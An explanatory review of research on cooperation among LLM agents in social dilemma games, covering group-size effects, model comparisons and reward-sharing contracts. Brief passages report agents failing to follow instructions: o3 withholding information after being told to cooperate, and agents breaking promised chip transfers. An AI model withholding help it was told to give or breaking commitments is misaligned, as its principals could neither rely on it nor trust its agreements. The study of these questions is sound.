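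Economists call this figure the marginal per capita return. In this game it also equals the self-interest level from Willis's doctoral work, which is the largest share of its own reward each agent can keep before contributing stops being its best choice. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation in LLMs, notes that Isaac and Walker varied the return and the group size separately in a 1988 experiment with people. Willis and his co-authors did not vary them separately. To keep the return at 0.50 in a group of 64, they would have needed to multiply the fund by 32, and full cooperation would then have paid each player 32 units instead of 2. The first version included a test with a multiplier of 3, and the second analysis came out much the same, but that multiplier raises the return in a group of 64 only to 0.05.

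The other games have the same problem. Suppose one agent always takes a double share of the common stock while all the others hold back. By the paper's formulas, over 20 rounds it earns 46 units in a group of four and 79 in a group of 64. If it held back too, it would earn 40 in either group. It gains less in the small group because its double share depletes the stock enough to reduce its own earnings.

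In many real situations, the incentive to cooperate weakens as groups grow. For example, an assistant that overuses a shared online service bears less of the slowdown when there are more users. The result is a fair warning about such services, but it does not show that LLM agents cooperate less in larger groups when each agent's incentive stays the same.

### Are newer models worse?

The February abstract also claimed that more recent models tended to produce worse outcomes than older ones when agents put individual gain first. The workshop paper includes no older models for comparison and omits this claim.

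The first version tested Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B. Each model came from a different developer, so no new model was compared with an older one from the same developer. Any effect of age therefore can't be separated from the effects of size and training.

Another problem is that the February prompt called the selfish attitude "exploitative", and a model that follows instructions well will write a more exploitative strategy when asked for one. Willis and colleagues acknowledged that the models may have interpreted the word differently. They also found that capability helped with both kinds of strategy. Claude's collective strategies were the only ones to get the best possible result from the common stock at every group size, and its exploitative ones spread most when users copied successful strategies.

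Large groups did badly in both versions, but the results for small groups changed a good deal:

| Welfare efficiency after cultural evolution | February, groups of 4 | May, groups of 4 | February, groups of 64 | May, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Goods | 20% | 65% | 12% | 4% |
| Collective Risk | 52% | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| Common Pool Resource | 73% | 91% | 5% | 15% |

In February, exploitative Claude agents won all 100 public goods runs at both group sizes. Between the versions, the researchers changed the models, the copying rule and the words for the attitudes. They also made the agents anonymous, whereas the February prompt had told the models that everyone could see everyone's moves. It is impossible to say which change raised the public goods figure from 20% to 65%, so the protection small groups offer looks less certain than the failure of large ones.

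A broader comparison suggests that the trend depends on the developer. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, asking for one move at a time and not telling the models to be selfish. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 39% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6% for GPT-5 Mini, but it rose from 8% to 57% over successive versions of Google's Gemini Flash.

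In the same study, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39% of the time and the larger Claude models 69% to 72%. Size may not explain the whole gap, because the larger models faced only fixed strategies such as Tit-For-Tat, while Haiku also played against other language models. Still, larger models might well have produced different results in Willis's games. The workshop paper used only small, cheap models, which the researchers ran at low reasoning effort to save money.

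### Other work on size and capability

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of group size more cleanly. Their agents met in random pairs, and each chose one of two words. Both gained points if the words matched and lost points if they did not. Every meeting was between two agents with the same possible rewards, whether the population had three agents or thousands.

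Larger populations settled on one particular word more reliably. With GPT-4o and one pair of words, 60% of runs ended on the favoured word with three agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and 100% with 1,000. In some cases a population settled on the word that its agents had individually tended to avoid. This is good evidence that tests on a few agents can miss what many will do, but it isn't evidence that large groups defect, because no agent in this game can gain at another's expense.

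In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven very small language models, including two copies of GPT-2 from 2019, compete for a resource that could serve only some of them at once. "Intelligence" here describes the population, specifically whether its agents used different models, learned from rewards and formed groups, so the experiment is less relevant to Willis's claim about newer models than the title suggests. Agents that flipped a weighted coin overloaded the resource least when it could serve fewer than about half of them, while the diverse, learning populations did best when it could serve more.

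For evidence on larger models, Johnson cites *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026). With four agents and room for two, larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%, compared with the 31% expected from coin flips. Mori and Johnson warn that the runs also differed in other ways, such as the personalities they gave the agents. In both experiments, an agent that held back scored a point whenever the resource was overloaded, so restraint was often the winning move rather than a sacrifice. The agents failed to coordinate, which is a different problem from the temptation to defect that Willis studies.

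Capable models did not always cooperate, even when helping cost them nothing. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told groups of ten agents to maximise their combined revenue by sharing information. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result and the weaker o3-mini reached 50%, but across all eight models capability and performance were not clearly related. When the researchers automated the sharing, o3 reached 95%, so it could do the rest of the task. A small bonus for sharing improved the results of models that had been withholding information, even though the researchers had already told them to cooperate.

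## Measuring how much reward agents must share

Willis and colleagues concluded from the 2026 study that large groups of LLM agents will need institutions that support cooperation, such as reputation systems or channels for communication. During his doctorate, Willis had studied another possible institution, a binding agreement to share rewards. One of his two papers on it covers games simple enough to solve exactly, and the other uses small neural networks that learn by trial and error, so neither tests LLM agents.

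### Reward exchange

In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) proposed that agents sign a contract before the game begins. Under this contract, which they call reward exchange, every agent keeps a share *s* of whatever it earns and divides the rest equally among the others. In a group of *n* agents, each one ends up with:

*s* × (its own reward) + (1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1) × (the sum of the others' rewards)

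Under the contract, the agents remain selfish, but each now has a stake in how well the others do. The contract creates no new reward and does not specify any agent's actions.

The self-interest level is the largest *s* at which cooperating is still every agent's best choice, whatever the others do. A level near 1 means agents need only a small stake in one another's rewards to cooperate. A low level means the temptation to defect is strong compared with the benefit of cooperation to any one agent. The level cannot fall below 1/*n*, because at that share everyone receives the average reward, so each agent does best by raising the total.

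This guarantee holds only for social dilemmas as Willis and colleagues define them, where the total reward rises whenever an agent switches from defecting to cooperating. Of the three games in the 2026 study, only the Public Goods Game meets that condition. In the Collective Risk Dilemma, a contribution is wasted unless it brings the group exactly to the threshold. In the Common Pool Resource game, the total is highest if everyone takes a double share in the last round. Willis and colleagues treat such games as part social dilemma and part coordination problem, because agents must also agree on who should cooperate and when.

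### The level in two familiar games

The following calculations are not in the papers. In the 2025 study's Prisoner's Dilemma, a player facing a cooperator gets 3 by cooperating. By defecting it earns 5 but keeps only 5*s*, and its opponent has nothing to share. Cooperating is at least as good if *s* is no more than 3/5. Against a defector, cooperating brings in 5(1 − *s*) from the opponent's winnings and defecting brings in 1, so *s* must be no more than 4/5. Both conditions have to hold, which makes the level 3/5. Each player must give up 40% of its reward, and the payoffs become:

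| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 for you, 3 for the other | 2 for you, 3 for the other |
| **You defect** | 3 for you, 2 for the other | 1 for you, 1 for the other |

A player who keeps exactly 3/5 of its reward is indifferent between cooperating and defecting against a cooperator, and giving up slightly more makes cooperation the better choice. Two cooperators lose nothing by the contract, since they swap equal amounts. Willis and colleagues' own example is a milder Prisoner's Dilemma, in which exploiting a cooperator yields 4 instead of 5 and the level is 3/4.

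In the 2026 Public Goods Game, the level is 2/*n*, the return that every member of the group gets on each unit contributed. Under reward exchange, a unit that an agent keeps is worth only *s* to it, the share of its own reward that it retains. Contributing the unit is worth 2/*n* to the agent, counting both its retained share of its own return and its share of everyone else's. Contributing is therefore better for the agent when *s* is below 2/*n*. In a group of 64, each agent would have to give away 97% of what it earns.

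Agents may still cooperate when the self-interest level is low. In the 2025 study, cooperative strategies cooperated with each other almost throughout without sharing any reward, because each could retaliate. The self-interest level ignores retaliation. Willis and colleagues set this stricter standard because retaliation makes cooperation possible but does not rule out bad outcomes, such as both players defecting for ever. Reasoning backwards from the last round, they find that a repeated game with a fixed and known number of rounds has the same level as a single round.

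### Signing and enforcing the contract

Once the game is over, an agent that promised to share 40% of its reward has an incentive to keep the full amount. Willis and colleagues don't settle how to enforce such promises, but they suggest several methods. Courts could enforce contracts between people or companies, and smart contracts (programs that carry out an agreement automatically) could handle payments. In some settings, concern for reputation might be enough. Agents could also submit programs to act for them, which the other agents would inspect before agreeing. The strategies in Willis's later studies are similar programs, although the players could not read one another's code.

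A more basic difficulty is that many rewards cannot be transferred. Tewolde and colleagues point out that an item may be worth far more to an owner emotionally attached to it than to anyone else. A patient also cannot hand over 40% of an early doctor's appointment. Money could stand in for the appointment, but the same sum matters more to a poor patient than to a rich one. Willis and colleagues accept that their method requires a common currency that all agents value equally.

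They suggest fisheries as an application. If fishing nations exchanged part of their profits, each would have less reason to overfish and more reason to keep the seas healthy. Profits can at least be exchanged, since they are money, but under this scheme every nation would gain by under-reporting its own.

Some agents may also refuse to sign a contract. In the game of Chicken, two cooperators get 3 each, a defector facing a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the other with 1, and two defectors get nothing. The level is 2/3. But a player who expects the other to cooperate anyway can get 4 by defecting without a contract but only 3 by signing one. Willis and colleagues concede that in games like this, no agreement is rational under every belief a player might hold.

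In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two selfish players should both want to sign, since otherwise they can expect only 1 each. With more players, however, an agent may prefer to let the others sign without it. Suppose three of the four agents in a Public Goods Game exchange rewards among themselves and keep just under half. Contributing then becomes their best choice, as the method above shows. They end up with 1.5 units each, while the fourth agent keeps its unit and gets 2.5, more than the 2 it would have had by joining.

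One remedy is to make the contract void unless everyone signs. An agent that refuses can then expect only 1 unit, because nobody will contribute. Tewolde and colleagues report an earlier result that cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma still fails when players can commit to payments unilaterally. Later designs therefore require the players to accept a contract before it takes effect.

### Choosing whom to pay

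Reward exchange treats all the other agents alike, which is wasteful if only some of them affect you. Willis and colleagues therefore also let agents choose who receives a share of their reward. A table, the transfer matrix, records these shares. Each row shows how one agent divides its reward, including the share it keeps, and each column shows what one agent receives. Each row must add up to 1, so that no reward disappears.

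Since agents may now keep different shares, Willis and colleagues judge each such table by the smallest share that any agent keeps. The general self-interest level is the largest value of this smallest share that any of these tables can achieve.

Two three-player versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma show when targeting helps. In both, a player who defects earns 1, and a player who cooperates gives up that 1 to provide 3 to others.

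- **Cyclical:** Ann's cooperation gives 3 to Bob, Bob's gives 3 to Cat, and Cat's gives 3 to Ann. Under equal sharing, half of what Bob gives away goes to Cat, who has no influence on his reward, and the level is 3/5. If he pays only Ann, he can give her a quarter of his reward and keep the rest. She then loses 3/4 by cooperating and receives 3/4 from Bob's gain. The level rises to 3/4.
- **Symmetrical:** Each player's cooperation gives 1.5 to each of the other two. Everyone depends equally on everyone else, so there is no waste to remove. The level is 3/5 with or without targeting.

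For less regular games, Willis and colleagues find the best table with a linear program, a standard method for optimising many quantities under linear constraints. The program maximises the smallest share any agent keeps while ensuring that, after the transfers, no agent ever gains by defecting. It must check this for each agent against every combination of the others' actions. In one three-player game with irregular payoffs, the players kept 36% of their rewards under equal sharing and 49% under the program's solution.

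The number of combinations doubles with each extra player. On a laptop, the program took about 86 seconds for 17 players, and the time roughly tripled with each extra player. At that rate, 30 players would take about four years. Real groups of assistants could easily be larger, so the method is practical only for small groups or for games regular enough to solve by hand.

The program also does not account for fairness. Willis and colleagues describe a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player's rewards are three times as large as the other's. If both cooperate, they earn 9 and 3. In one solution, each player gives half of its rewards to the other, which leaves both with 6. The richer player still does better than the 3 it would get if both defected, but it could reasonably object to losing a third of its earnings.

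The poorer player does not need that much to make cooperation worthwhile. Willis and colleagues suggest that a neutral party, which they call the lawyer, could hold the surplus and pay it out by an agreed rule to players who cooperated. In their example, the players end up with 8 and 4. The players would still have to agree on the rule, and Willis and colleagues leave that question to later work.

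People outside the contract may also be worse off. Willis and colleagues acknowledge that collusion between firms is also a form of cooperation, and a contract to share profits could help firms collude.

### Why some large groups need more sharing

Whether a larger group has to share more depends on who affects whom. The table applies the paper's formulas to larger versions of the same game, with targeted payments allowed:

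| Share each agent can keep | 4 agents | 16 agents | 64 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent affects one neighbour | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Each agent affects all others equally | 50% | 17% | 5% |
| One central agent deals with all the others | 50% | 17% | 5% |

When an agent's cooperation helps one neighbour, that neighbour receives the whole benefit and can share enough of its reward to make cooperating worthwhile, however many other agents there are. If the benefit is spread over 63 others, each receives very little and has little to offer in return. With equal sharing, each of the 63 gives that agent only about 1.5% of its reward, but every agent needs the same incentive from all the others, so each gives away about 95% in total. In the game with a central agent, that agent is the limiting factor because it has to share its own reward with every other player.

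Willis and colleagues also studied a circle in which each agent affects everyone, with the effect halving at each step of distance. There the level falls only to about 43%, however large the group becomes, because sharing reward with the two nearest neighbours is enough.

The shared online service in the 2026 study's example resembles the game in which each agent affects all others equally. Splitting the users into small pools with separate limits might increase cooperation more than any realistic amount of reward sharing. In the Public Goods Game, agents in a pool of four would need to share half their rewards instead of 97%.

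### Games that agents learn to play

Real situations rarely have a payoff table. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis and colleagues estimated the self-interest level for games that last 2,000 steps, where agents move around a map and their actions change what is available later. They used three games from Melting Pot, a collection of test environments that Leibo had developed with others.

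They trained the agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and gradually repeats those that earn more. The procedure had three stages:

1. They trained one agent alone, then added others one at a time, each learning to maximise its own reward.
2. They introduced reward exchange and lowered *s* in steps, continuing the training at each step. With seven agents, *s* went from 0.77 down to 0.14, which is equal sharing.
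3. They looked for the largest *s* at which the group's total reward was about as good as the best they had found.

This is a hard test because the agents start out selfish. If they switch to cooperating, the shared rewards probably keep agents from getting stuck in the selfish outcome.

In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples from six patches. Apples grow back faster when more are left, and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. With two to four selfish agents, the apples lasted in all five training runs. With five or more, the agents stripped the patches and the total harvest collapsed.

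In Clean Up, apples grow only if an agent cleans a river. Before reward exchange, three agents would clean until apples appeared and then all leave to pick them. Afterwards, one agent cleaned full-time and earned only its share of the reward from the others' apples. If *s* were 0.25 and the other six picked equal amounts, the cleaner would earn 86% as much as each of them.

The average total rewards near the thresholds were:

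| Share kept (*s*) | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 | – |
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 0.18 | – | 4,313 |

Willis and colleagues put the level between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up, so agents in both games had to give away roughly 70% or more of what they earned.

The jump in Commons Harvest is large enough to be convincing, but the difference between the two games is too small to be. Each average comes from only five runs. The researchers rejected a value of *s* if its result was worse than the best with a p-value below 0.1, a more lenient standard than the usual 0.05. For Clean Up, the p-value at 0.29 was 0.06, so with the usual threshold the estimate would have been 0.29 to 0.33, the same as for Commons Harvest.

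"Best" also means the best that these agents learned to do. Even after recovering, the seven agents in Commons Harvest together collected fewer apples than one agent did alone. They would all have been better off if six had done nothing and the seventh had shared its apples with the group.

As a check, the researchers trained new groups from agents that had only ever played alone. These groups did not learn to cooperate without sharing, but they did when they shared rewards at the estimated level. They also earned more at that level than with fully equal sharing, perhaps because each agent could still see some effect of its own work. Groups that shared slightly less than the estimated level also learned to cooperate, but more slowly. The estimate is therefore better understood as the amount of sharing needed to make an already selfish group cooperate. Agents that have not yet learned to defect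 may need less.

The third game, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a social dilemma. Five agents choose between red mushrooms, which reward only the eater; green ones, which reward everyone; and blue ones, which reward everyone else. Sharing rewards did not raise the group's total reward. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so even a selfish agent does well to eat green ones, because it gains again when others eat the new growth. When the researchers mixed more and less cooperative agents, the total was highest when only one agent was of the less cooperative kind, so the game does not meet their definition of a social dilemma.

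Agents that started out in the full group of five still ate almost only red mushrooms. The benefit of eating green ones came too late for them to connect it with the choice. Their behaviour looked selfish because of a failure to learn, not because of their incentives, so no contract would have corrected it. An estimated level can therefore depend on how well the agents learn as well as on the game.

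### Contracts between LLM agents

Other researchers have tested LLM agents with contracts, but none of these tests used Willis's scheme of sharing a fixed proportion of all rewards. Most of the contracts tie payments to particular actions. *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and Damani, 2024) did the same for learning agents in simulations of traffic and pollution. Willis and colleagues object that such a contract may need to set a payment for every combination of actions in every situation, whereas theirs needs a single number.

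In simple games, LLM agents can agree on payments that support cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues had six models propose contracts, vote on them and then play under the winning contract, with its payments enforced. On a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 100% is the payoff if everyone cooperates, the models averaged 80%, compared with 7% without any mechanism. One version of Gemini 3 Flash reached 114%, while the much older GPT-4o reached only 45%, which was still better than it did without contracts.

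In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) gave LLM agents a harder task. Two players crossed a board by spending coloured chips, and often needed chips that only the other player had. When agents promised to supply chips for each other's moves, they failed to do so 32% of the time on average, sometimes because they had run out. The failure rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for a small Qwen model. With a contract that transferred the chips automatically, both players reached the goal in 79% of games in which each needed the other, up from 61%.

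Another of their contracts was closer to reward exchange, because players agreed in advance to give away part of the points they would earn for finishing. On boards where one player could finish alone and the other needed help, 39% of these agreements gave points to only one side. Stronger players who made take-it-or-leave-it offers came out 7.4 points ahead on average, when the bonus for finishing was 20 points.
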